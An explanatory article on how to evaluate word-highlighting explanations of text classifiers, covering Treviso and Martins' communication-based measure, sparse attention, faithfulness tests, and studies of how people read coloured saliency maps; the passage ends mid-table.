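The extreme case is an explainer that forwards the whole review. It would send the same message about any classifier, so the message can't contain information about this one. The layperson may still get a high score, because it acts as a second classifier reading the same text. On full film reviews, a bag-of-words model was right 89% of the time and Treviso and Martins' neural network 92%. Even if the two never made a mistake on the same review, they would agree on 81% of the reviews. Their accuracy alone would produce this agreement, without any explanation.

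An empty message is equally uninformative, but it doesn't always lead to a low score. In one of Treviso and Martins' tasks, the classifier decides whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. The layperson sees the whole second sentence, and the explainer picks words only from the first. With no words from the explainer, the layperson still matched the classifier about 74% of the time. Adding a single word raised this by at least four percentage points, and only that gain can be credited to the explainer.

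### How explainers choose their words

Picking a few words out of a review resembles an older problem called feature selection. Someone building a spam filter may start with a vocabulary of hundreds of thousands of words and want to keep only the useful ones. Guyon and Elisseeff divide feature selection methods into wrappers, filters and embedded methods, and Treviso and Martins apply the same division to explainers. The main difference is that traditional feature selection chooses words once, during training, and discards the rest. An explainer chooses again for each text, since "shares" may matter in one news article and not in the next.

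A wrapper tests how the model behaves with different sets of words, without looking inside it. In traditional feature selection, it might start with no words and keep adding the one that most improves the predictions, or start with all of them and keep removing the least useful. Testing every combination is impractical, because 30 words have more than a billion subsets. Among explainers, erasure and LIME are wrappers, since both rerun the classifier on altered copies of the text. In their pure form they don't need the internal numbers h, so people outside the company that owns a classifier can use them. Treviso and Martins' erasure explainer does need h. It blanks out the word with the largest attention weight, reruns the classifier and repeats until it has enough words, so it is closer to attention methods than its name suggests.

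Wrappers can need to run the classifier many times. In *The Query Channel*, Karakaya and Ercetin (2026) proved a limit on what methods like LIME can learn from a given number of runs. They too treat explanation as communication, but their message travels from the classifier to the explainer. Suppose that five words in a 280-word review determine the label. There are about 14 billion ways to choose five words out of 280, so finding the right five takes about 34 bits of information, or the answers to 34 perfectly chosen yes-or-no questions. If each run supplies half a bit, no method can reliably find all five words with fewer than about 68 runs. They also found cases where procedures modelled on LIME failed even though the best possible method could have succeeded with the same number of runs. An explainer that stops too early may pick different words each time someone runs it on the same review.

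A filter scores every word and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Gradient explainers are filters, and so are explainers that keep the words with the largest ordinary attention weights. Treviso and Martins' gradient explainer multiplies each word's gradient by the word's own vector and ranks the words by the size of the result.

Filters are usually fast, but a method that scores words separately can miss their combined effect. Guyon and Elisseeff show that two features that are useless individually can be decisive together. This happens in the four reviews above, where "good", "bad" and "not" each occur in one positive and one negative review. Treviso and Martins suggest that gradient explainers may have a similar weakness.

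An embedded method builds the selection into the model itself. The traditional example is a linear model with a penalty on the total size of its weights, which pushes many of them to exactly zero. Among explainers, the clearest example is a rationale model, in which one part of the network picks out words and another part classifies the text from those words alone, so the classifier has to work from the same message that the layperson receives.

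Rationale models are awkward to train because each word is either in the rationale or out of it. A network learns through many tiny helpful adjustments, but a tiny adjustment usually doesn't change which words are selected. Researchers get around this by letting the network pick words at random, with probabilities that can change gradually, but this complicates training. Treviso and Martins proposed sparse attention as a simpler alternative.

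### Attention weights that reach zero

An attention network gives each word a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. It then uses the weights to average the vectors that represent the words, and chooses a label based on that average. Suppose three words in our review, "waste", "time" and "was", have scores of 1.2, 0.8 and 0.1.

The usual conversion is softmax, which raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. The results here are 3.32, 2.23 and 1.11, so the weights are about 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. Because e to any power is greater than zero, every word gets a weight above zero. For a long review of 280 words, the explainer therefore has to cut the list off at an arbitrary point, such as after the top ten.

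Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, proposed a conversion that can produce zeros. Sparsemax finds the weights closest to the original scores that add up to 1 and include no negative numbers. It does this by subtracting the same threshold from every score and replacing negative results with zero. To find the threshold, suppose that only "waste" and "time" get nonzero weights. Their scores add up to 2, 1 too many, so each must lose 0.5. The score of "was" is below 0.5, so its weight is zero, as supposed. The weights are 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and "was" is left out of the message.

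Softmax and sparsemax belong to a family of conversions that Peters, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, named entmax. A number called α controls how readily weights fall to zero. Setting it to 1 gives softmax, and 2 gives sparsemax. Treviso and Martins also used the version halfway between them, 1.5-entmax. It halves the scores, subtracts a threshold, replaces negative results with zero and squares the rest. The threshold is chosen so that the squares add up to 1, and in our example it is about −0.18.

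| Word | Score | Softmax | 1.5-entmax | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| waste | 1.2 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.7 |
| time | 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.3 |
| was | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0 |

With 1.5-entmax, "was" stays in the message. It would drop out only at a score of −0.4 or lower, whereas sparsemax removes it at any score up to 0.5.

The explainer sends every word whose weight is above zero, so nobody has to set the length of the message beforehand. On full film reviews, sparsemax kept 13 words on average and 1.5-entmax kept 28.

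Treviso and Martins argue that sparse attention favours faithfulness, because the mechanism that supplies the explanation also influences the decision. A word with a weight of zero adds nothing to the average from which the classifier chooses a label. But before the network calculates any weights, it reads the review in both directions and replaces each word's vector with one that also reflects the surrounding words. The new vector for "time" may contain a good deal of information about "waste", so "waste" may affect the label even if its own weight is zero. A rationale model doesn't have this problem, since the words it leaves out never reach the part that classifies.

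Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, measured how much this mixing matters in classifiers of film reviews and newsgroup posts. For each new vector, they calculated how evenly the words of the text influenced it, from 0 (a single word) to 1 (all words equally). The averages ranged from 0.46 to 0.91 with sparsemax and from 0.48 to 0.93 with softmax, so sparse attention barely reduced the mixing. As attention became sparser, it also agreed less with gradient scores for the words. They saw no reason to believe that sparsity makes attention a better guide to the model's behaviour.

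These measurements rely on gradients, and Meister and colleagues accept that gradients don't always show which words mattered. But the network's structure alone shows that a word with zero weight may still have affected the decision. Meister and colleagues also note that Treviso and Martins found sparsity helpful. Both findings can be right, because a layperson can infer the label from the selected words even if those words didn't produce it.

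Research on sparse attention has continued in newer networks. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) uses entmax, while other work adds a training penalty for spreading attention. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes two small networks that learned to add two-digit numbers, one with such a penalty and one without. Both got the sums right. The ordinary network's attention was scattered, but the sparse network attended to the two digits it had to add, and then to the carried 1 only when there was one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, also credits this kind of training with making attention patterns interpretable, but lists as a drawback that an already trained language model has to be fine-tuned. Anyone who learned addition at school can check the sparse network's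 pattern against the method they were taught. No such method exists for deciding whether a film review is negative, so a tidy attention pattern is much harder to check there.

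## How does this differ from measuring which words the model used?

An attribution method measures how much each word contributed to a classifier's decision, and its scores are right or wrong whether or not anyone reads them. When explanation is treated as communication, it can also fail by leaving the layperson with a false idea of what the classifier did, even if every score is correct.

Unlike attribution scores, CSR therefore depends on the recipient. If someone who knows no English took the layperson's place, the scores for our film review would stay the same, but CSR would fall to the level of guessing.

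### Testing a highlight without a reader

Researchers can check whether highlighted words mattered to a classifier without asking anyone to read them. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven collections of texts in which people had marked the words that support each label, and proposed two tests that researchers still use. Both start from the probability that the classifier gives to the label it chose. Comprehensiveness is how far this probability falls when the experimenter deletes the highlighted words. Sufficiency is how far it falls when the experimenter deletes everything else:

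comprehensiveness = p(whole text) − p(text without the highlight)

sufficiency = p(whole text) − p(highlight alone)

A good highlight has high comprehensiveness, because the classifier needed those words. It also has low sufficiency. The name is confusing, because a low value means the words were enough by themselves.

Suppose a classifier reads "The plot is not good" and gives the label "negative" a probability of 0.90. One explainer highlights "not" and another highlights "not good".

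| Highlight | p without the highlight | Comprehensiveness | p from the highlight alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| not good | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.02 |

Deleting "not" from "The plot is not good" leaves "The plot is good", so the label's probability collapses and "not" scores higher than "not good" on comprehensiveness. But "not" alone gives little information about a film, so "not good" scores higher on sufficiency. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that the two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, and that each can also conflict with a third common test. They trace the conflict to the highlight, which has no stated meaning. It could mean that the label depended on these words or that these words were enough to produce it.

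The two results are more informative together. If a review contains two damning passages and either would have been enough for the classifier to reach its label, highlighting only one gives good sufficiency and poor comprehensiveness. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026) interprets this combination as a sign that the highlight justifies the label on its own but the classifier could have reached the same label from other words.

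The sufficiency test is close to Treviso and Martins' game, but the classifier itself takes the layperson's place, and a classifier responds to its own quirks. The classifier that associated "Posting" with atheism would probably predict atheism again if shown only that word, so the highlight would pass the test and still mean nothing to a person.

Both tests also tend to favour long highlights. An explainer that highlights the whole text gets a sufficiency of exactly zero, which is a perfect score even though the highlight is uninformative. To address this, DeYoung and colleagues either limited highlights to the average length that people had marked or averaged the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, confirm that sufficiency by deletion is always achievable and sometimes uninformative.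 They also examine a stricter version, in which every text that contains the highlighted part must get the same label. The one-word review "great" fails this version because "not great" contains the same word but has a different label. Nine of the ten datasets they checked, which covered molecules, proteins, peptides and opinions in text, contain at least one such case. On those nine, no explainer can meet the stricter standard for every example if the classifier gets all the labels right.

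Deleting words also produces texts unlike any that the classifier learned from. If the probability falls when the text is cut to "The plot is", the reason may be the missing words or the strangeness of the fragment. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) therefore also uses "soft" versions of both tests. Instead of removing whole words, these blank out random parts of each word's vector, in an amount that depends on the word's score.

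Subject to these cautions, the tests do separate good explainers from random ones. DeYoung and colleagues applied four explainers to the same classifier of film reviews. The last column below shows how well each explainer's scores matched the words people had marked, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Explainer | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Match with human highlights |
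|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.280 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.385 |
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.417 |
| Random scores | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.259 |

LIME did best on both tests of influence, but its scores matched people's choices only slightly better than random scores did. Attention matched people's choices best but had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three methods, not counting the random baseline. Someone who chose an explainer because its words looked sensible would therefore have chosen attention. The measures don't always conflict, since LIME came first on all three in two of the seven collections.

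### What people see in coloured words

None of these numbers measures what a reader takes from the scores. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues studied that directly in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022). They showed 150 sentences from online reviews to 50 crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. They told the crowdworkers only that a program was judging whether each sentence was positive or negative, and that a deeper red behind a word meant it had more influence on the program. The crowdworkers then rated, from 1 to 7, how important they thought one word in each sentence had been to the program, which produced 7,500 ratings.

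The scores behind the colours were random, which let the researchers separate the effect of the colour from the effect of everything else. A real model's reasoning can look senseless too. If participants had simply read the colours, nothing else would have affected their ratings. The researchers fitted a statistical model that adds up a separate curve for each possible influence and allows for people who rate everything high or low.

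Colour had by far the largest effect, so most of the message did get through. But several things that should have been irrelevant also shifted the ratings:

- Longer words got higher ratings, up to about eight letters, after which the effect reversed. At the same shade of red, "watching" would tend to seem more important than "was". The likely reason is that a longer word has a larger coloured area.
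- Words in longer sentences got lower ratings.
- Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings than neutral ones, as if people were partly reporting what they themselves would have relied on.
- A word's rating depended on how its colour ranked among the others in the sentence, as well as on the colour itself.
- Ratings crept upwards over the course of the 150 sentences.

The participants' comments support this account. One rated a red full stop only 3 out of 7 and was "uncertain why the period at the end of the sentence would be important".

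Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment twice, first with 25 German speakers and a supposed fact-checking program, then with 60 new participants who saw English reviews with scores from integrated gradients, a real attribution method. Word length was the only irrelevant influence that appeared in all three studies. Whether a word was positive or negative had an effect in the first study but not in the third, and the German study didn't test this. There is therefore stronger evidence that the display distorts people's reading than that their own opinions do.

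The third study also tested two ways to correct these effects. The first replaced the colours with a bar chart in which every word's bar had the same width, and this removed the effect of word length. The second kept the colours but made words paler if the study's statistical model predicted that people would overrate them, and deeper if it predicted that people would underrate them. This removed the upward drift over time, but it replaced the original word-length effect with a different one that was just as distorting. Most of the other effects remained with both methods.

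Bars may also take more effort to read. *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025) compared several ways of showing attention weights on medical documents, and participants reported the most effort and frustration when bar length showed the weights. People may therefore be unwilling to use bars, even if they read them most accurately.

In a follow-up, *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) tested whether the words next to a word affect how people read it. They showed 100 participants 150 sentences from Wikipedia, again with coloured words and a supposed fact-checking program. For 64 participants, random scores determined the colours. The other 36 saw colours based on scores from SHAP, a popular method that averages a word's effect on the output over many combinations of the other words.

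With random scores, the effect depended on whether the two words belonged together. In a common phrase such as "New York", a deeper red on "New" made people rate a moderately red "York" as more important. When the two words were unrelated, a strongly coloured neighbour made a word seem less important by contrast. Left and right neighbours also had different effects. The SHAP group showed both effects too, but within phrases the influence came from the word on the right. The researchers suspect that this is because SHAP scores for adjacent words aren't independent of each other.

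This inconsistency makes it hard to write a simple rule for correcting the colours. Jacovi and colleagues describe their study as only a "proof of existence" for English text with coloured words, though it reproduced the effects of word length and time that Schuff and colleagues found. They question whether explainers should keep presenting importance one word at a time, since people read in phrases.

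CSR would miss most of these misreadings, because a reader can misjudge the weight of every word in a film review and still name the right label. The ratings require more from the reader than Treviso and Martins' game does, and they are closer to what the review's author wanted to know.

### When an accurate highlight misleads

Readers can also misunderstand a highlight by seeing intention behind it. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg start from the finding that people see intentions almost everywhere. In a well-known 1944 experiment, participants who watched an animation of geometric shapes described the shapes as having feelings and goals. Jacovi and Goldberg call this social attribution, and they expect it to happen whenever someone sees what looks like highlighter marks.

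People highlight text for at least two purposes. A student who marks the key passages of an article before an exam, without knowing the questions, is summarizing it. A lawyer who has already decided what to argue and marks the passages that support it is collecting evidence. Readers will assume that the highlighted text includes everything important if they take it for a summary, but not if they take it for evidence.

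The problem is sharpest for rationale models, in which a selector chooses the words that a predictor will classify. Researchers generally treat these highlights as faithful by design. DeYoung and colleagues didn't run their two tests on them because the predictor sees no other words. But Jacovi and Goldberg point out that the selector could make the decision before choosing the words, instead of summarizing the text and leaving the decision to the predictor.

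Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate how this can happen with an invented review of a film about Iran, in which the highlight shows "disappointed" instead of "Iran". Normally "disappointed" would be a weak clue, since reviewers also write "not disappointed". Suppose only 60% of reviews containing the word are negative. If the selector passes the word on only when it has already classified the review as negative for other reasons, the review might be negative in 98% of the cases where the predictor receives "disappointed". The predictor therefore learns to answer "negative" whenever it receives that word. "Iran" determined the label, even though the predictor received only "disappointed". They call this a dominant selector, and distinguish it from Trojan explanations, in which the selected words work as a private code.

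A reader would struggle to detect a dominant selector. In *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe one that itself classifies the whole text, then passes on the three most positive or most negative words to match its classification. Its highlights would look reasonable. They also tested two real selectors. When they replaced one word with a near-synonym, such as "writer" with "author", the selection changed in 23% of cases for one model and 34% for the other, even though the label stayed the same. They then asked graduate students who knew machine learning to identify which selection came from the original sentence and which from the altered one. The students got 45 of 80 right, when guessing would have given about 40. The test was small, but its participants knew far more about machine learning than a layperson does.

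Jacovi and Goldberg propose to reverse the order of work, in a procedure they call predict-select-verify:

1. The predictor reads the whole text and chooses a label.
2. The selector picks out words that support this label.
3. The predictor reads only those words, and the highlight counts as valid only if it chooses the same label again.

The selector can no longer influence the decision, because the decision comes first. The highlight now serves only as evidence, so readers are right to treat it that way. The classifier also loses no accuracy, whereas rationale models usually make more mistakes than classifiers that read the whole text. Many highlights would pass, and Jacovi and Goldberg recommend choosing among them by contrasting the label with the one the user expected.

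However, the third step is a yes-or-no version of the sufficiency test and has the same weakness. Suppose a predictor that reads the whole review chooses "negative" because of "Iran", but would also choose "negative" if it read only "disappointed". The selector can offer "disappointed", the check will succeed, and the reader won't learn that "Iran" drove the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge this limit and don't promise that the highlight includes everything the predictor used. Their remedy gives the highlight a true but modest meaning, and a person with a complaint may need to know more.

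Zheng and colleagues object to the remedy for two other reasons. They think the selection should come before the decision and be made by a selector people can understand, and they warn that a predictor may respond arbitrarily to a text with most of its words missing. Jacovi and Goldberg had already partly addressed the second objection by including texts with random words hidden when they trained the predictor. The first objection is harder to meet, because Zheng and colleagues' own experiment suggests that nobody yet understands how such selectors choose words.

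### Should faithfulness come first?

The case for putting faithfulness first is strongest when someone's rights depend on the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation of it. If the explanation is convincing but false, the judge will give weight to reasoning the program didn't use. They say this may be the worst possible outcome. An obviously bad explanation would at least put the judge on guard.

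The same danger arises in American credit law. When a lender refuses a loan, it must send the applicant its principal reasons. As Shanklin and colleagues explain, the official guidance requires these reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The requirement exists partly on the theory that lenders who have to explain themselves are less likely to discriminate. This only works if the reasons are true. Suppose a model refuses an applicant because of a characteristic that the law protects, but the letter gives "insufficient income" as the reason. The applicant would understand the letter, and any stranger who read that reason could guess that the lender had refused the loan, so the letter would count as a success in Treviso and Martins' game even though it hid an illegal decision. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document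 Classification* (2026) raises the same concern about programs that classify legal texts, where a false explanation can make a biased decision look principled.

Testing that letter on readers would not reveal its fault, because the fault is a mismatch between what the letter says and what the model did. To find it, an auditor would have to change the protected characteristic and run the model again. The faithfulness-first side is right on this point, and Treviso and Martins don't really dispute it, since they offer communication success as a measure of plausibility.

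People can still draw false conclusions from accurate scores. The participant who saw a red full stop gave it 3 out of 7. The scores in that experiment were random, but a real classifier might well depend on punctuation. The display would then have been accurate, and the participant would still have believed that the full stop hardly mattered. People dispute a decision based on what they believe about it, so an accurate display that leaves them with a false belief may help them no more than an inaccurate one.

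A false explanation can be harder to correct than a confusing one. A reader who can't make sense of an explanation can ask for another, but the applicant who received the false letter has no reason to ask, because the letter made sense. That is a good reason to check faithfulness first when the explainer has something to hide. But misreading can go unnoticed too. In Schuff and colleagues' experiments, a word's length affected how important it seemed to readers, who could not have felt this happening.

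A deeper reply is that nobody can fully define faithfulness without considering the recipient. Shanklin and colleagues argue this using a method that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons in refusal letters. The method compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, divides the difference in their risk scores among the factors responsible, and names the factors with the largest shares. When two factors have an effect only together, it splits the effect between them.

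Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit applications add 2.5, regardless of the other factors. The method splits the 4 points equally between the first two factors, so a letter with room for two reasons lists the late payments and the recent applications. Those two factors do have the largest shares, but correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either factor in the letter. If the record of heavy credit use were an error, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

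Ranking the factors by what each would change on its own doesn't always solve the problem. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one changes nothing, so this method would give neither any weight. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the model's behaviour doesn't determine which ranking is right. Someone has to decide whether the letter is meant to divide up responsibility for the refusal or to help the applicant find a mistake.

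## Which explainers get the decision across?

In 2020, Treviso and Martins compared explainers on five standard text datasets. Their classifiers were recurrent neural networks, which read a text word by word and keep a running summary. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, have since largely replaced recurrent networks. SST contains single sentences from film reviews and IMDB contains full reviews, each labelled positive or negative. Yelp reviews carry one to five stars, and AG News articles are either business or world news. SNLI is the sentence-pair task described earlier.

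### Scores with a program as the layperson

The simple linear program served as the layperson. The explainers sent five words for SST and ten for IMDB and Yelp. The table gives the CSR as a percentage.

| Explainer | SST | IMDB | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 69.41 | 67.30 | 58.27 |
| Erasure | 80.12 | 92.17 | 78.72 |
| Gradients | 79.35 | 86.30 | 70.54 |
| Attention (highest weights) | 84.18 | 93.06 | 81.00 |

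Attention came first on all five collections, followed by erasure, then gradients, then random words. Attention beat gradients by more than ten points on Yelp but by only one on AG News. On AG News, even ten random words let the layperson name the classifier's label 92% of the time, because almost any handful of words shows whether an article is about business.

The similar results for attention and erasure mean little, because the erasure explainer also relies on attention weights and the two explainers' messages overlapped by 85% on average on IMDB. Comparing attention with gradients is more informative, because their messages overlapped by only 35%.

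The explainers sent different messages about a review praising a documentary on Mardi Gras beads, which Chinese workers make for very little pay. The classifier labelled the review positive. The attention explainer sent "excellent", "great", "film", "movie" and "besides", and the layperson answered "positive". The gradient explainer sent "hurt", "horrible", "a", "excellent" and "couldn", and the layperson answered "negative".

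The other review calls the detective series *Barnaby Jones* bland. The gradient explainer sent "miscast", "excellent", "remembered", "it" and "badly", and the layperson answered "negative", as the classifier had. The attention explainer sent "figuring" and "wished" instead of "it" and "badly", and the layperson answered "positive". Neither method shows whether a word counted for or against the label, so "horrible" appeared in a message about a favourable review, and "excellent", which the reviewer said of the theme song, appeared in messages about this unfavourable one.

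### Why the classifier has to stay the same

A high CSR doesn't always mean the explainer is good. If a classifier labeled every review positive, the layperson would soon learn to answer "positive" every time, and the CSR would be 100% even if the explainer sent random words.

The problem also affects working classifiers. On SNLI, the four words with the highest sparsemax weights gave a CSR of 82.9%, against 78.7% for softmax. But replacing softmax with sparsemax changes the classifier as well as the explainer, so CSR can't show whether the messages became clearer or the new classifier's decisions were easier to guess. For the same reason, a rationale model's 87.4% on Yelp, the highest score of any explainer on that dataset, doesn't show that it explains better than attention.

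The layperson's training matters too. For the *Barnaby Jones* review, the erasure explainer and an explainer attached to a 1.5-entmax classifier sent the same five words: "wished", "remembered", "strangely", "miscast" and "excellent". Both classifiers had predicted "negative". A person would have seen no difference between the two messages, but one layperson answered "positive" and the other "negative", because each had learned from a different explainer's messages.

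### The test on people

Treviso and Martins then used people as the layperson instead of a trained program. They drew 200 film reviews from IMDB and 200 sentence pairs from SNLI. Two people guessed the labels of the reviews, and two others guessed those of the pairs. Each message had five words for a review or four for a pair, and readers of the pairs also saw the whole second sentence, as the program did. Nobody told the readers which explainer had chosen the words. The table compares the readers' CSR with that of the trained programs on the same texts.

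| Explainer | Reviews, people | Reviews, program | Pairs, people | Pairs, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 89.25 | 94.00 | 72.50 | 73.50 |
| Gradients | 73.50 | 84.50 | 65.75 | 72.50 |
| Attention | 89.25 | 93.00 | 72.00 | 76.50 |

On the reviews, people named the classifier's label in 357 of 400 judgements when the words were selected using attention, and in 294 of 400 when they were selected using gradients. The same two people judged both kinds of message, so a difference between readers can't explain the gap, which is also too large to be an accident of which 200 reviews the researchers drew. People's success rate fell more than the program's with gradients, perhaps because only the program had been able to learn what the odder word choices meant.

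These readers were probably not laypeople. Treviso and Martins don't describe the readers' background, but the acknowledgements thank seven colleagues for group discussions and for taking part in the human evaluation. Two of the seven, Ben Peters and Vlad Niculae, had developed entmax with Martins. The test shows that the words selected by attention suggested the classifier's label to two readers who hadn't seen the review. Two readers are too few to show how much people differ, or whether someone who knows nothing about classifiers would do as well.

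Even these readers' confidence is hard to interpret. They could tick a box when unsure, and did so for 23% of the attention explainer's messages about reviews but only 5% of the erasure explainer's. Yet the two sets of messages contained mostly the same words and got the decision across equally often.

On the sentence pairs, people shown the words that attention selected gave the correct answer 82.75% of the time but the classifier's answer only 72% of the time. They seem to have worked out for themselves how the two sentences were related. Readers who do this lower the explainer's score when the classifier makes a mistake that a person wouldn't make.

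### How many words to send

The program's CSR falls again when messages get too long, so a short message can work better than the whole text. The layperson program classified 89.5% of IMDB reviews correctly from ten words chosen by attention, slightly more than the 89.0% that a program of the same kind classified correctly from whole reviews. The classifier had processed the whole review, so its attention weights could help exclude words that would have caused a weaker program to misclassify it.

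Treviso and Martins also tried the game on machine translation, where the decision to convey is the next word of a German translation. The layperson sees the German words so far and a few words from the English original. It guessed the next word 22% of the time with no English words and 62.6% of the time with one word chosen by attention. Sending three or five words instead of one made almost no difference. Gradients ranked the words less well, so sending more of them helped. Accuracy rose from 35.2% with one word to 40.3% with five, and was still improving at that point.

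The explainer can add less on SNLI, because the second sentences contain strong clues to the answer. Showing the layperson four random words from the first sentence raises their score only from about 74% to 75.8%, and showing four words chosen by attention raises it to 78.7%.

Longer explanations affected people and programs differently. The sparse-attention classifiers allow a fair comparison because the same classifier's decision can be explained with either a fixed number of words or every word with a weight above zero. For film reviews, going from 5 words to about 27 with 1.5-entmax lowered people's CSR from 89.25% to 86.5%, a difference that could be chance. For sentence pairs, going from 4 words to about 13 raised people's CSR from 70% to 75.25%, while the program's fell from 81.5% to 77%.

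The first sentence of a pair has only 14 words on average, so 13 words are nearly all of it. A person can often guess the original sentence from its shuffled words, but the program can't. People also gave the correct answer more often with the longer messages, 87% of the time instead of 80.5%, so they may have become better at the task without learning any more about the classifier.

### Does attention deserve its lead?

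Treviso and Martins suggest that attention did well because it is part of the classifier and directly influences the decision, whereas gradient and erasure explainers are applied after the decision. This reason isn't very convincing, because they themselves classify an explainer that keeps the words with the highest softmax weights as a filter, like the gradient explainer. Influencing the decision is also an argument for faithfulness, which CSR doesn't measure.

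Researchers were already arguing about whether attention is faithful. Jain and Wallace had argued against this in 2019. They found that attention weights agreed only weakly with gradients and with the effect of deleting single words, although those two measures agreed well with each other. They also found that very different weights could produce nearly the same output, as when the most attention moved from "waste" to "was" in the film review.

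Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the first point convincing but disputed the second. A network computes its attention weights with a component trained together with all its other parts, but Jain and Wallace detached the weights from that component and searched for new ones separately for each text. A review of 179 words has 179 weights, while a classifier with two labels outputs a single number, so we should expect many sets of weights to lead to the same number. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that attention is meant to provide an explanation, not the only possible one.

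Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore set a harder test by training whole networks to make the same predictions as the original with attention weights as different as possible. They found such networks, but the weights differed less from the original's than those Jain and Wallace had found. They then gave various sets of weights to a much simpler model that processes each word without its neighbours, and measured how well it classified the texts. The scores below are F1 scores, which count both missed positives and false positives and equal 1 for a perfect classifier.

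| Source of the weights | SST | IMDB | Anemia records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for every word | 0.812 | 0.863 | 0.873 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.817 | 0.888 | 0.920 |
| Original network | 0.824 | 0.905 | 0.931 |
| Network trained to differ | 0.592 | 0.700 | 0.932 |

The simple model did better with the original network's weights than with weights it learned itself. On film reviews, the alternative weights worked much worse than the originals, so they weren't an equally good account of which words matter. But on hospital records of patients with anemia they worked just as well, so the objection to attention still holds there.

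Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the classifiers needed attention. On AG News, a network that had to give every word equal weight scored 0.960, against 0.964 with normal attention. They concluded that datasets like this can't help settle the dispute, since "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Attention still had the highest CSR on AG News among explainers of the softmax classifier, which shows that an explainer can have a high CSR even when the classifier doesn't depend on its attention weights.

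The experiment with the simple model suggests a better reason for attention's success. Attention seems to pick out words that are informative by themselves. Such words suit both the simple model and Treviso and Martins' layperson, which treat each word separately and ignore how words combine. A word can be informative in this way even if it didn't cause the decision.

Surveys have not identified a best explainer. *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020) describes evidence that attention weights can be interpretable under some conditions, but not when the classifier reads a single text, because the weights then act as a gate. Four of Treviso and Martins' five collections consist of single texts. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) advises extreme caution in drawing conclusions from attention, but says the weights can help diagnose a model that focuses on the wrong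 part of its input.

### From recurrent networks to transformers

Treviso and Martins' recurrent classifiers had one set of attention weights for each text, but a transformer has many. The small version of ELECTRA, a transformer, has 12 layers with four sets each, so explaining its decisions by attention requires choosing among 48 sets or combining them.

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi and colleagues ranked seven explainers for BERT, another transformer, on IMDB reviews. They trained simulators to imitate the classifier. The simulators received the explainer's highlights during training but not during the test. With 2,000 training reviews, a simulator trained without highlights predicted the classifier's label 92.6% of the time. Attention highlights raised this to 95.2%. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank text to the real one, raised it to 93.6%,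 while the gradient method that Treviso and Martins had used gave 92.2%.

That training method pushed the simulator to put its own attention on the highlighted words, which might have favoured attention-based explanations. But these explanations also came first when the simulator instead learned to predict which words the explainer would highlight. They came a close second with a recurrent simulator that had no attention mechanism.

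The lead disappeared when Pruthi and colleagues tested people. Thirty crowdworkers studied 40 reviews with highlighted words, then predicted the classifier's labels for 20 reviews without highlights. Those shown words chosen by attention scored 69%, compared with 68% for LIME and 75% for random words. None of the differences was statistically significant, so the test gives no evidence that attention helps people more than random highlighting does.

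A later study by Treviso, Martins and others, *Learning to Scaffold* (Fernandes et al., 2022), had less clear-cut results. It trained simulators of an ELECTRA classifier on 500 to 2,000 IMDB reviews, again with explanations only during training. The table shows how often, in percent, the simulators predicted the classifier's label.

| Explanation during training | 500 reviews | 1,000 reviews | 2,000 reviews |
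|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7 | 83.4 | 84.8 |
| Gradients, as in 2020 | 84.8 | 81.2 | 83.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 83.0 | 81.8 | 84.2 |
| Attention, all layers | 83.0 | 85.7 | 90.1 |
| Attention, last layer | 80.9 | 83.2 | 91.5 |

Gradients did best with 500 reviews, while attention from the last layer was worse than no explanation. With 2,000 reviews, attention from the last layer did best and gradients made the simulator slightly worse. When the task was to rate machine translations, the gradient method from 2020 made simulators worse, but a simpler method using only the size of each word's gradient helped about as much as attention averaged over all layers. Treviso and Martins' finding against gradients therefore applies to one way of using them.

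In a more recent comparison, attention did worse than another method. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, studied BERT and BART, a related transformer, on SNLI and on FEVER, a dataset for checking claims against evidence. Their simulators saw the whole text with the important words marked, in both training and testing. The table shows how many F1 points the marks added, on a scale of 0 to 100.

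| Model and task | SHAP | Attention | Integrated gradients |
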